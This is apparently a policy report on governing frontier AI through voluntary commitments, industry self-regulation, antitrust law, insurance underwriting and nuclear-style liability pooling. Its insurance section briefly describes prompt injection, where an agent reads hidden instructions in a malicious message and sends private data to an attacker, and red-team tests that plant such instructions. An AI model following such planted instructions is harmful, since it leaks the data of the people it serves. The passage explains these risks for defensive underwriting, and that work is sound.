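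These scores reflect disclosure as much as conduct. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping thieves, would still score zero. A company can also raise its score by describing precautions that it applies badly. The result is still poor, because a promise to the public has little value if the public can't find out whether the company kept it.

The easiest Seoul commitment to check is the one to publish a framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. Twelve of the 20 companies eventually published one. xAI had only a draft by the deadline and finished the document in August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published safety information weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians then accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honoring them. Both sides could make a case, partly because the commitments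 call for transparency without saying how soon after a release a company must provide it.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent, so companies could improve considerably by copying one another. Nearly all the companies failed to quantify the risk they would accept or to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development.

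Nobody can estimate AI's accident rates well, so it is debatable whether methods from older industries suit it. But that is a weak excuse for the missing pause thresholds, because the companies had promised something very close to them in Seoul. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its general rule about halting also seems inconsistent with the Seoul agreement, which it had signed. The company faced no formal consequence because the agreement provided for none.

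The two studies suggest that voluntary commitments get companies to publish documents and adopt some common practices. They provide much less evidence about whether the commitments made any model safer. Some companies would have done the same things without signing, and neither study compares signatories with similar companies that did not sign.

### The chemical industry's test of rules without sanctions

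The chemical industry is one comparison for AI. In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant part-owned by the American company Union Carbide killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, and public trust in the whole industry fell. Canadian chemical makers launched a program called Responsible Care in 1985, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988. Members had to accept its codes of practice on plant safety, pollution, emergency planning and other matters. For more than a decade, members did not need outside certification, and the association had no explicit penalties for those that did not follow the codes.

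King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with government data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Dirtier companies were more likely to join, and after joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the program's reputation while doing little to earn it.

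Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for differences between companies that joined the program and those that did not, since members might have done even worse outside it. They followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent relative to comparable plants. Pollution across the whole sample fell by about 4 percent a year over the same period.

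The same two economists then found nearly the opposite for accidents in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013). Membership reduced accidents by about three per 100 plants per year, or roughly 69 percent. The drop was larger for accidents connected with the program's safety codes.

The results probably differ because one measured accidents and the other measured pollution, since the program, the years and the researchers were the same. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment, injures its workers and attracts press coverage. Routine emissions mostly harm other people, and a plant can often release them legally. Companies therefore had their own reasons to follow the program's advice on accidents, but few to spend money on its advice about pollution. The emissions data also came from the companies, so members may have appeared to pollute more partly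 because they reported more completely. The estimate for accidents is less certain because accidents are rare, but the effect is too large to dismiss easily.

For AI, this suggests that voluntary rules will work best against failures that hurt the developer, such as the theft of its model or an embarrassing break-in by its agents. They will probably do least about risks that fall mainly on outsiders, such as help with a biological weapon that nobody can trace to a particular model. The low scores for protecting model weights don't fit this pattern, since theft hurts the developer, but secrecy may partly explain them. The American chemical association later made outside certification compulsory, a sensible response to the weakness King and Lenox had identified.

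### The call to slow down together

A developer gives up far less by promising to run tests than by promising to develop its next model more slowly. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Governments and companies could use these tools later to slow development, so an employee could sign without believing that a slowdown was already necessary.

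Amodei went further on September 12, writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*). Under his three-step plan, companies would first accept embedded evaluators. Developers in democratic countries would then work with their governments on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally the United States would seek coordination with China. He wanted to keep American controls on exports to China in the meantime.

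Amodei put the evaluators first because they would let each company check that the others were keeping to an agreed pace. As in the two-company example, a conditional promise works only if each party can see what the other is doing. Starting with evaluators also allowed Anthropic to begin alone, since it did not need a competitor's consent to admit them.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favorably to the essay within days. Their support shows that the idea had become respectable among fierce competitors, but it didn't commit them to anything. OpenAI's conduct is somewhat better evidence. On September 28 it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and the next day Altman said that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model," as Rugaber and colleagues report. But OpenAI made the decision to halt on its own and could reverse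 it without consulting anyone.

Critics of self-regulation object that the people proposing the rules are the ones who need regulating. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei is probably sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and would change whenever they got in its way. He notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race and not worried enough to delay its sale of shares. In his view, supervisors inside banks are effective only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Without that backing, he expects evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the false accounts of the energy company Enron. He also expects evaluators to eventually apply to join the engineers at the next desk, who earn five times as much.

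His point about enforcement is persuasive, but whether a slowdown would benefit Anthropic depends on who has to slow down. The leading developer would keep its lead and could earn money from it for longer if every developer slowed by the same amount, but Anthropic would lose its lead if it slowed alone. A rival could therefore reasonably support a slowdown in principle but distrust any particular formula Anthropic proposed.

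Others doubt that any voluntary arrangement will be enough. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters after the Accord that only strong liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned the faith in self-policing, citing the recent hacking incidents. But his colleague Shri Narayanan thought the Accord balanced room for innovation with regulation, and noted that innovation includes work on making models safer.

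When Amodei turned his call into an outline for legislation in November, Sacks called it "regulatory capture," Axios reported in December. He meant that a leading company was trying to shape the rules in its own favor. Karpf shares that suspicion but wants the government to regulate the companies more aggressively and on its own terms. Sacks instead praised the Accord, under which the companies largely regulate themselves. But if rules written by industry leaders are suspect, it is hard to see why making them voluntary would make them trustworthy. Sacks could answer that a bad voluntary rule does less damage because a start-up can ignore it.

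The administration's main argument against slowing down is competition with China. Trump said in September that the race would have a winner and a loser. The week before, the two governments had agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said he had not wanted to cooperate much because the United States was ahead. Amodei agrees that authoritarian states must not win the race, which is why he rejects a general pause. He and the administration disagree about how much of its lead the United States can give up for safety. Unless China joins, a pact among American companies can't slow development by more than that lead without letting China move ahead.

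### What antitrust law allows

Competitors who agree to slow down also face antitrust laws, which are meant to make them compete. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts treat some of these agreements as illegal even if the result is harmless or useful. These include agreements between rivals to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or produce less. Executives can go to prison for the clearest violations.

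Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The challenger must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then point to benefits for competition, such as a better product, and the challenger can reply that they could have achieved these in a less restrictive way. A shared method of testing models for biological risks would normally be judged this way and would probably survive, as long as the companies did not use it to shut out a competitor. Steel conduit makers lost in the Supreme Court in 1988 because they had used a safety code for that purpose.

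A joint promise to delay new models is much riskier, because it looks like an agreement to produce less. Safety may not be an adequate defence. An engineers' society once barred its members from competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, holding that companies may defend an agreement by showing that it helps competition, but not by arguing that competition itself is harmful. An AI developer that defended a joint slowdown by saying the race was too dangerous would be making much the same argument.

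Governments have also prosecuted companies for slowing technology down together. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced air pollution, and they settled the case without a trial. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The Commission accepted some other cooperation between the carmakers, such as standardizing the filler neck for the cleaning fluid. Competition law usually allows companies to agree on a common way of doing something, but they can be penalized for agreeing not to outdo one another.

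Conditional promises can also raise antitrust problems. A company that decides on its own to slow down breaks no antitrust law. But a chief executive who announces that the company will delay its model if rivals delay theirs may be inviting them to make an illegal agreement. The FTC brought a case over such an invitation in 2010 against the truck rental company U-Haul, whose chairman had used a call with investors to encourage a competitor to match higher prices. A delay for safety has a very different motive, but a cautious lawyer would still want to review the promise before the company announces it.

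#### The September lawsuit

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that public support for slowing down by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to an Associated Press report that month. The subscribers need evidence of an actual agreement, since the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behavior by competitors does not by itself establish one. They also have to show that the agreement harmed them, for instance by giving them a worse service for the same price.

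An antitrust suit can discourage cooperation even if it fails. Successful plaintiffs collect three times their damages, and even a weak case may force companies to hand over internal messages. A company's lawyers could therefore advise it to skip even a legal meeting about test standards.

#### Guidance, waiver or law

Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. In 2014 the department told a company called CyberPoint that it did not intend to challenge a proposed platform for sharing information about cyberattacks. AI developers could submit a common testing protocol for review, together with rules that keep prices, customers and release dates out of their discussions.

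The department can change its mind after issuing such a letter, and the letter does not bind courts, state governments or private plaintiffs. It would not have prevented the September lawsuit, though a company could cite it as a sign that the government saw no harm.

Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would cover talks about safety. A statutory waiver could also protect companies against private suits. The Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry in emergencies, already contains a model. Under the act, companies that carry out a voluntary agreement approved by the government have a defence against antitrust suits. The government supervises their meetings, and the attorney general has to find that no less restrictive agreement would achieve the same purpose. The emergency agency FEMA used this procedure in 2020 to let competing suppliers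 coordinate deliveries of protective equipment during the pandemic.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Altman has said that safety work doesn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November also opposed a formal exemption, but they welcomed guidance from regulators.

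The experts' preference for guidance over an exemption makes sense for most of what the companies say they want to do. They can already exchange warnings about jailbreaks, write common tests and hire evaluators, and clear guidance would reassure their lawyers without permitting them to discuss anything else. An exemption is harder to confine, because discussions of how fast to develop models soon turn to when to sell them. The White House signatures on the Accord are no substitute for guidance or an exemption. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that officials had known of it and tacitly approved.

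Guidance will not make a joint slowdown legally safe, however, because regulators can't promise that a court will accept it. To slow down together safely, companies need either an antitrust exemption or a law that sets the pace for all of them. They can ask for such a law together, because antitrust law protects joint appeals to the government even when the companies would profit from the result.

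## Getting AI risks insured

An insurer can make a safety rule a condition of cover without waiting for competitors to agree or for a legislature to act. But it will offer cover only if it can estimate what claims will cost, and many insurers doubt they can do this for AI.

### What makes a risk insurable

In 1982 Baruch Berliner set out nine criteria for judging whether insurers can cover a risk. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, applied them to generative AI, which creates text, images, code and other content. They wrote the report for the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies.

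| Criterion | What an insurer needs | Finding for generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that occur by chance, in a fairly predictable pattern | Failures are hard to foresee, and few tools exist to check a system |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case the insurer can survive | Fails: one fault in health care, finance or widely used code could cost too much |
| Average loss | A moderate cost per incident | Fails: fines and reputational damage could be large |
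| Loss frequency | Enough similar incidents to learn from | Little data so far, but probably enough in the medium term |
| Information | Knowledge close to the customer's own | Fails: insurers struggle to verify the risks and how businesses manage them |
| Premium | A price that covers losses and that customers can afford | Uncertainty pushes prices up, which hurts small businesses most |
| Coverage limit | A maximum payout high enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
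| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Harmful or biased content may make some cover unacceptable |
| Law | Clear, lawful terms | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

The Geneva Association (2025) singles out the same three failures in its summary. The list of failures in the CSIS paper on insurers' retreat from AI does not match the Association's verdicts, because it includes loss frequency and leaves out average loss. Jia and colleagues call their ratings subjective and invite insurers to dispute them.

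The verdict on average loss seems the easiest to dispute. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy that cost the airline a few hundred dollars, and most chatbot mistakes probably cost less. The verdict is based more on possible losses than on a record of claims. An insurer can also limit its maximum loss from a single customer, but the limit doesn't protect it if thousands of customers claim at once, and it may leave the customer with too little cover.

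The lack of information is harder to dispute but easier to fix. An insurer that inspects and tests a customer's system can learn much of what the customer knows, and perhaps things the customer doesn't. It can then charge careful customers less and refuse reckless ones. CSIS considers the lack of information the most fundamental failure because fixing it would make the others easier to fix.

The evidence suggests that AI incidents are becoming rarer relative to use but more serious. Trout and colleagues describe an analysis in which recorded AI incidents doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use grew about 4.5-fold a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80 percent over the period, though they warn that the data is too noisy for strong conclusions. The worst incidents have become more serious, and consumers in the United States filed some 800 AI-related lawsuits in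 2025, up 140 percent from the year before. Insurers can cope with rare losses or large ones, but it is difficult to use past claims to price losses that are becoming both rarer and larger.

Jia and colleagues also surveyed 600 people who make or influence insurance decisions, in six countries, in February 2025. More than 90 percent wanted cover for generative AI, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more for it. Jia and colleagues call this willingness surprisingly high. It may be partly because respondents did not have to commit any money, and all of them already used generative AI and bought insurance. A bigger worry for insurers is that interest was strongest among businesses that used AI most often or had suffered severe failures, which is the pattern adverse selection would produce.

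### Silent coverage and the new exclusions

More than 60 percent of the medium-sized and large businesses in the survey thought their existing insurance covered generative AI. Many were probably right, because a policy can cover AI losses without mentioning or pricing them, which is known as silent coverage. Trout and colleagues report that as of March 2026, silent coverage accounted for over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to losses from AI agents.

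Under silent coverage, an old professional liability policy may pay when a hospital group's AI billing agent sends out wrong bills, as it would for a clerk's mistake, but neither side can be sure until a dispute is over. The insurer has collected no premium for the agent, and its managers can't see how much AI risk they hold because it is spread across cyber, professional, general liability and other policies. They also can't learn much from claims involving AI if nobody has labeled them as such.

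Insurers are responding by excluding AI risks from their policies. Many American insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk that is unrelated to the international standards organization. Since January 2026, ISO has offered three AI exclusions that insurers can add to general liability insurance, which covers a business when it injures other people or damages their property. Jergler (2026) gives Verisk's description of them in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury," which includes defamation. CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the separate cover for a company's products and completed work.

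Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has sued Google, saying it lost tens of millions of dollars in contracts because Google's AI search feature made up claims about it. A company smaller than Google would normally rely on its general liability policy in such a suit, but either CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 could leave it without cover.

The exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, a phrase American courts often read broadly. Suppose a roofing contractor uses a chatbot to draft a work plan, and a worker then leaves a ladder unsecured and it falls on a passer-by. The insurer could argue that the plan contributed to the accident. *Viewpoint* (Phillips, 2026), an article on cyber insurance, warns that insurers could use a broad exclusion to refuse a claim just because someone used an AI tool, even if human error was the main cause. ISO's definition of generative AI also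 covers any trained system that can create content, so it treats a program that drafts letters the same as an agent that moves money.

#### Filing an exclusion and applying it

An insurer licensed in a state generally has to file new policy wording with the state's regulator before using it. Once the regulator accepts it, the insurer can add it to all, some or none of its customers' policies. If the wording removes cover, a customer normally loses that cover only when the policy comes up for renewal, usually once a year.

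More than 60 insurance groups have filed AI exclusions, but neither that figure nor the 80 percent approval rate measures how many businesses have lost cover. CSIS describes the insurers as securing the option to exclude AI risks, and Phillips notes that not all of them have used it. In Jergler's article, Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, predicts that they soon will.

Some insurers already exclude generative AI from their policies. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) counted 2,369 records of such exclusions in force in August. A month later, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) warned that brokers might not have noticed the resulting gaps in coverage. The United States has about six million businesses with employees, so thousands of policies are still a small share.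 *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November the exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies. CSIS thinks the next round of renewals could make them the norm, which is possible, but the counts so far don't show that this has happened.

John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, said a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money by arranging cover, so they would prefer insurers to offer more of it. Trout and colleagues defend exclusions as a healthy correction of mispriced policies, provided insurers sell replacement cover. Rosanes's August article found none among state-licensed insurers with approved products. Businesses that want the cover back must therefore turn mostly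 to specialists, whose policies usually lack the state guarantee that pays claims when a licensed insurer goes bankrupt.

### Policies that name AI

A few insurers sell affirmative coverage, which explicitly includes AI losses and sets the terms for paying them. Some add this coverage to an existing policy, and others sell it separately.

| Seller | What it offers | Notable condition or limitation |
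|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Payment when an AI model performs worse than promised, with no lawsuit needed for some losses | Its experts examine the model, and the price depends on the error rate |
| Armilla | Legal costs and damages from a model's errors, including invented answers | Insurers at Lloyd's of London bear the risk |
| CFC | Explicit AI cover in seven existing types of policy since June 2026 | The AI cover comes as part of a broader policy |
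| AXA XL | An addition to cyber policies for contaminated training data, missing usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI law | Mainly for companies with their own generative AI models, and perhaps not for users of services such as ChatGPT |

Testudo, which compiles data on AI lawsuits, also sells specialist policies. So does the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which publishes a safety standard for AI agents. In China, the insurer PICC is piloting cover for AI-generated content that infringes copyright or damages someone's reputation.

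Insurers in this market cover at most about $25 million to $50 million per customer. That may be enough for a hospital group with one billing agent, but it is far less than a large bank would want, and a frontier developer could cause even larger losses. Trout and colleagues think businesses could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data, tests and standards. Limits would have to rise at least twentyfold in four years, so this is better read as an ambition than a forecast.

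Their report is the most detailed account of how to insure AI agents, but many of its authors work for companies that could sell the additional testing, standards and insurance it recommends. Four, including the lead author, list AIUC as their affiliation. Others work for the insurers Generali and QBE or the broker Aon. Researchers from universities, AI companies and nonprofits also took part, and listed authors did not necessarily endorse every claim. The method below follows the report's proposal. Insurers already use parts of it, but few if any use all of it.

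### How an underwriter assesses an AI system

The underwriter begins by finding out what the system does. For the hospital group's billing agent, the important questions are whether it sends bills or only drafts them, how many it handles, what data it can see, and who checks its work. It also matters who is responsible for the agent and whether that person understands its safeguards.

A useful check is the "rule of two," which says an AI agent should have at most two of three powers: reading material from untrusted outsiders, seeing private data, and communicating externally or making important changes. An agent with all three can read a malicious message, follow the instructions hidden in it, and send private data to the attacker. For example, a medical group's billing agent has all three if it reads letters from patients, sees medical records and sends bills. The group could fix this by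 having an employee approve every bill before it goes out.

#### The audit

Next, an auditor checks the system against a standard, so the underwriter doesn't have to design a new inspection for every customer. AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, dates from 2025 and applies to businesses that build or deploy agents, but not to the developers of the underlying models. Every quarter, AIUC revises the standard and requires certified agents to pass independent performance tests.

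Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three other standards by how each treats hallucinations, false answers that a model presents as fact. AIUC-1 calls for specific safeguards, such as filters that check answers against source material, and makes certification depend on test results. NIST's voluntary framework identifies the problem and recommends safeguards. STAR for AI, from the nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance, has only a general requirement to check a system's output. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't mention hallucinations and leaves each organization to decide how to verify its system.

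AIUC-1 gives an insurer the most specific evidence, but it requires more work from its users and changes constantly. Trout and colleagues admit these drawbacks and disclose their conflict of interest.

A company that sells both certificates and insurance policies has mixed incentives. It earns more if more customers pass certification, but it loses money on careless customers if it also pays their claims. Armilla, however, sells and manages policies on behalf of Lloyd's insurers, which pay the claims. A certifier in that position has less reason to be strict unless its own income falls when claims rise.

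#### The tests

The underwriter also needs to know how well the safeguards work. In a performance evaluation, testers give the agent realistic work, such as a thousand invented patient files, and count the wrong bills. The count helps the insurer estimate how often the agent will fail. In red teaming, testers attack the agent, perhaps by hiding instructions in a patient's letter, to find out how much damage it could do. If several agents work together, testers can also feed false data to one of them and see whether the others catch the error or spread it.

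Testing AI models can reveal differences that a questionnaire would miss. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from comparable models by different developers, the results varied widely, apparently because the developers' safeguards differed. An insurer that charged all users of these models the same price for copyright cover would risk adverse selection.

#### The conditions

The insurer then uses what it has learned to set the contract's terms. It can require the hospital group to keep logs of everything the agent does, have staff approve large bills, repeat the tests every quarter, and report any change of model. It can also exclude losses that begin with a failure at the model's supplier, because such a failure could hit many customers at once.

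A less obvious term defines which losses count as one event. Suppose a bad instruction causes the agent to overcharge 400 patients, at a cost of $20,000 each, or $8 million in total. The group's policy has a deductible of $500,000 per event. If the overcharges count as one event, the insurer pays $7.5 million. If they count as 400 events, each falls below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. After the September 11 attacks, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. An AI policy could avoid a similar dispute by stating that all errors from the same faulty instruction or dataset are one event.

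### Working out the premium

Suppose the insurer thinks the billing agent has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a loss that costs the insurer $5 million after the deductible. The expected loss is 2 percent of $5 million, or $100,000 a year.

The insurer adds a margin to that amount, here 40 percent, because the 2 percent may be wrong and because the insurer must keep capital in reserve for bad years. The total is then $140,000. If running costs and profit take 30 percent of the premium, the $140,000 has to be the other 70 percent, so the premium is $200,000.

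The margin depends on how many similar policies the insurer sells. With 1,000 policies, it would expect 20 losses a year and would rarely see more than 30. With ten, it would collect $2 million a year in premiums, and a single loss would use up two and a half years' worth. This calculation assumes that losses are independent, which they would not be if policyholders shared a faulty model.

Suppose the 2 percent comes from multiplying two guesses. The agent has a 10 percent chance each year of developing a serious billing fault, and the staff have a 20 percent chance of missing it until it becomes expensive. To test the second guess, the insurer plants 100 faults in a copy of the system and counts how many the staff miss.

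| Test result | Share of faults the insurer assumes staff will miss | Yearly chance of the loss | Expected loss | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 20% | 2% | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Staff miss 5 of 100 | 10% | 1% | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Staff miss 40 of 100 | 50% | 5% | $250,000 | $500,000 |

If staff miss five faults in 100 trials, a cautious insurer assumes they miss 10 percent, because staff with that miss rate could miss only five by luck. A larger test with the same miss rate would justify a bigger discount. Staff may be more alert when they know about the test, so the insurer should plant the faults without warning them.

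A good result would save the group $100,000 a year, which could easily pay for the test. A small clinic with a $10,000 premium would save only $5,000, probably less than the test would cost. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that their method is too labor-intensive for many customers. Insurers would have to automate the tests or rely on certificates to serve small businesses.

One formula for pricing AI insurance multiplies the cost of an incident by its probability and by the amount of use, adjusts for the system's design, the industry and the risk of many losses at once, then divides the result by one minus the profit margin. Measuring use directly is better than estimating it from the customer's revenue, because a large company may run one small agent while a start-up runs thousands.

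Insurers have traditionally offered narrow cover for a new risk and widened it as claims data accumulated. Cyber insurance began this way in the late 1990s and took about 20 years to mature. Trout and colleagues argue that this won't work for AI, because today's claims involve systems that will soon be obsolete. Testing the current system avoids that problem, but tests can only find the failures that testers think of, so insurers will still need claims data to learn which failures the tests missed.

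### After the policy starts

The group may replace the model, increase the number of bills or let the agent negotiate payment plans, any of which could make the original premium wrong. For now, the practical answer is for the insurer to repeat the tests and give the group time to fix any problems. If the group doesn't fix them, the insurer can raise the premium or decline to renew.

Later, insurers could get data directly from the companies that supply the models. A supplier can see which version a customer uses, whether the customer has switched off a safety filter, and how often the customer's agent takes risky actions such as moving money. With the customer's permission, an insurer could use this data much as car insurers use data from devices that record how people drive. This would cost less than frequent audits, but customers may be reluctant to let an insurer watch their business so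 closely.

When something goes wrong, the insurer's first task is to limit the damage. Cyber insurers already run hotlines that connect customers with lawyers and technical investigators. If an AI billing agent failed, someone would also have to stop it, restore an earlier version and find the bills it had already sent.

The insurer then has to decide whether the policy covers the loss. If the policy excludes failures of the underlying model, investigators can test that model with the same instructions but without the group's software and data. If the model makes the same mistake, the supplier is probably at fault; otherwise, the group's setup probably is. But models can answer the same question differently each time, and the supplier may have withdrawn the version involved. American courts generally make an insurer prove that an exclusion applies, so an insurer without good logs may have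 to pay for a loss it meant to exclude. The supplier's records could help, but it has an interest in showing that its model was not to blame.

### How fire insurers did it

Insurers faced a similar problem when electricity began to replace gas lighting. Bad wiring caused fires, and few people could tell good equipment from bad. In 1893, insurers sent the engineer William Henry Merrill to Chicago to inspect electrical installations around the World's Fair. A year later, they funded the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL.

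UL wrote standards for electrical and fire safety equipment, tested products against them, and let manufacturers put its mark on those that passed. Insurers treated the mark as a sign that a product was insurable, and retailers and large buyers began to ask for it. Electrical codes later required some products to carry a listing from an approved testing organization such as UL. UL still writes standards and tests and certifies products, though insurers no longer fund it.

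Insurers also graded whole towns. A rating schedule that dates back to 1915 scored each town's fire defenses, and insurers used the scores to set premiums. Its modern version gives up to 50 points for the fire department, 40 for the water supply, 10 for emergency communications and 5.5 for preventive work such as public education. A separate schedule uses more than 1,200 pieces of data to rate how well communities adopt and enforce building codes. A town council can use these schedules to work out which improvement would raise its score most and so lower residents' premiums. Trout and colleagues want a comparable score for AI agents, based on their safeguards, monitoring and test results.

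This system worked partly because fires were common, so insurers soon learned which equipment burned, and a laboratory could reproduce the fault. A wire that passed the test also behaved much the same in every building. An AI agent can behave differently after an update, or when a customer changes its instructions, so a certificate for an agent has to name the exact version and settings the auditors tested.

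Demand also mattered. Lenders commonly required fire insurance, so owners couldn't easily ignore what insurers wanted, and manufacturers without the mark lost sales. Businesses can still deploy AI agents without specific cover. Exclusions may change this if large customers start requiring suppliers to prove they have AI insurance, as they already do for other risks.

The fire insurers also shared the cost of testing, since any of them might cover the building where a bad wire started a fire. AI insurers have a similar shared interest but are tempted to keep their data to themselves, because an insurer that prices a new risk better than its rivals can win the best customers. American law already allows insurers to pool claims data, so competition is the main obstacle to sharing it.

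The biggest difference between AI and electrical safety standards is how quickly they go out of date. In 1995, UL investigated a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking, and it published a standard the next year. The national electrical code required the device in 1999. Four years was fast for building safety, but a four-year-old AI standard would describe systems that hardly anyone still used. AIUC avoids this by rewriting its standard every quarter, but legislators can't easily write such a frequently changing text into law. They could instead require a current certificate from an approved tester, as the electrical codes do, so that the tests could change without a new law each time.

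## How nuclear operators, insurers and the US government shared accident risk

Unlike fire insurers, who had learned from thousands of fires, insurers who considered covering nuclear power in the 1950s had no accidents at commercial reactors to learn from, and one bad accident could have ruined them. The United States dealt with this by dividing the risk among insurers, reactor operators and the government. The operators later began to inspect one another. Some researchers want AI developers to copy this arrangement.

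### A pool, a cap and a federal promise

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, but utilities and equipment makers held back because a serious accident could produce claims far above any insurance they could buy. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress, explains that lawmakers wanted to guarantee money for victims and remove this obstacle to investment.

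In 1956, insurers formed a pool now called American Nuclear Insurers. In a pool, many insurers each take a small share of every policy, so a single accident does not cost any of them more than it can afford. The first policies paid up to $60 million, according to American Nuclear Insurers.

In September 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which promised up to $500 million more in federal money and capped everyone's combined liability for an accident at $560 million, or about $5 billion in 2019 prices. The cover extended to anyone legally responsible, such as the maker of a faulty valve, so victims did not have to work out which company's insurer to pursue. In 1966 Congress removed the need for victims of a major release of radiation to prove that anyone had been careless. They would still have to prove their losses and show that the radiation had caused them.

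In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's promise with the operators' own money. After a large accident at any reactor, every operator would owe a payment called a retrospective premium, then limited to $5 million per reactor. By November 1982 the country had 80 large reactors, so their operators could owe up to $400 million in total. Together with $160 million of private insurance, this covered the whole $560 million, and the government's promise lapsed for large reactors.

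### Who would pay today

As of July 2025, an operator buys $500 million of liability insurance for each site from the pool, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors. For a site with one reactor, the insurance costs about $1.1 million a year, or 0.2 percent of the cover.

If the damage exceeds $500 million, operators owe retrospective premiums of up to about $158 million for each reactor. The scheme includes 95 reactors, one of them closed, so the premiums could raise about $15 billion. If a court finds that this may not be enough, operators owe up to 5 percent more. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the premiums as a form of self-insurance by the industry.

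Suppose an accident causes $5 billion of damage to the public. The insurance pays $500 million, and the other $4.5 billion is split equally across 95 reactors, or about $47 million each. Companies owe this amount for every reactor they own, however careful they have been, so a company with 20 reactors owes nearly $950 million. The company that caused the accident pays at the same rate, so if it has only one reactor, it pays about 1 percent of the losses above the insurance.

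| Who pays | Most they can owe | $5 billion accident | $20 billion accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers in the pool | $500 million | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| All operators, through retrospective premiums | About $158 million per reactor | $4.5 billion | $15.0 billion |
| All operators, through the 5 percent surcharge | About $7.9 million per reactor | Nothing | $0.8 billion |
| Nobody, unless Congress acts | No fixed amount | Nothing | $3.7 billion |

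Congress has committed to consider further relief if damages exceed roughly $16.3 billion, but it has not promised a specific sum. A federal court must approve a plan for dividing the money once payments pass 15 percent of the funds, which keeps the earliest claimants from using it all.

Retrospective premiums work only if operators can pay them, so the law also limits yearly payments, currently to about $25 million per reactor. At that rate, operators would need about two years to pay for the $5 billion accident. Arceneaux and colleagues tested the finances of selected operators and found that they could afford between $20 million and $50 million a year for each reactor. Above that, smaller companies and those with several reactors might fail to pay. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a 2004 review by Congress's audit office, looked at reactors owned by limited liability companies, a legal form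 that can shield a parent company from its subsidiary's debts. The fund also loses $158 million in potential payments whenever a reactor closes and leaves the scheme.

### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act call its cap on liability a subsidy, because operators pay nothing for the risk of damage above the cap. Arceneaux and colleagues report that, in operators' own studies, the worst accidents would cost between $6 billion and $57 billion in damage outside the plant, depending on the site. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan cost more than $200 billion.

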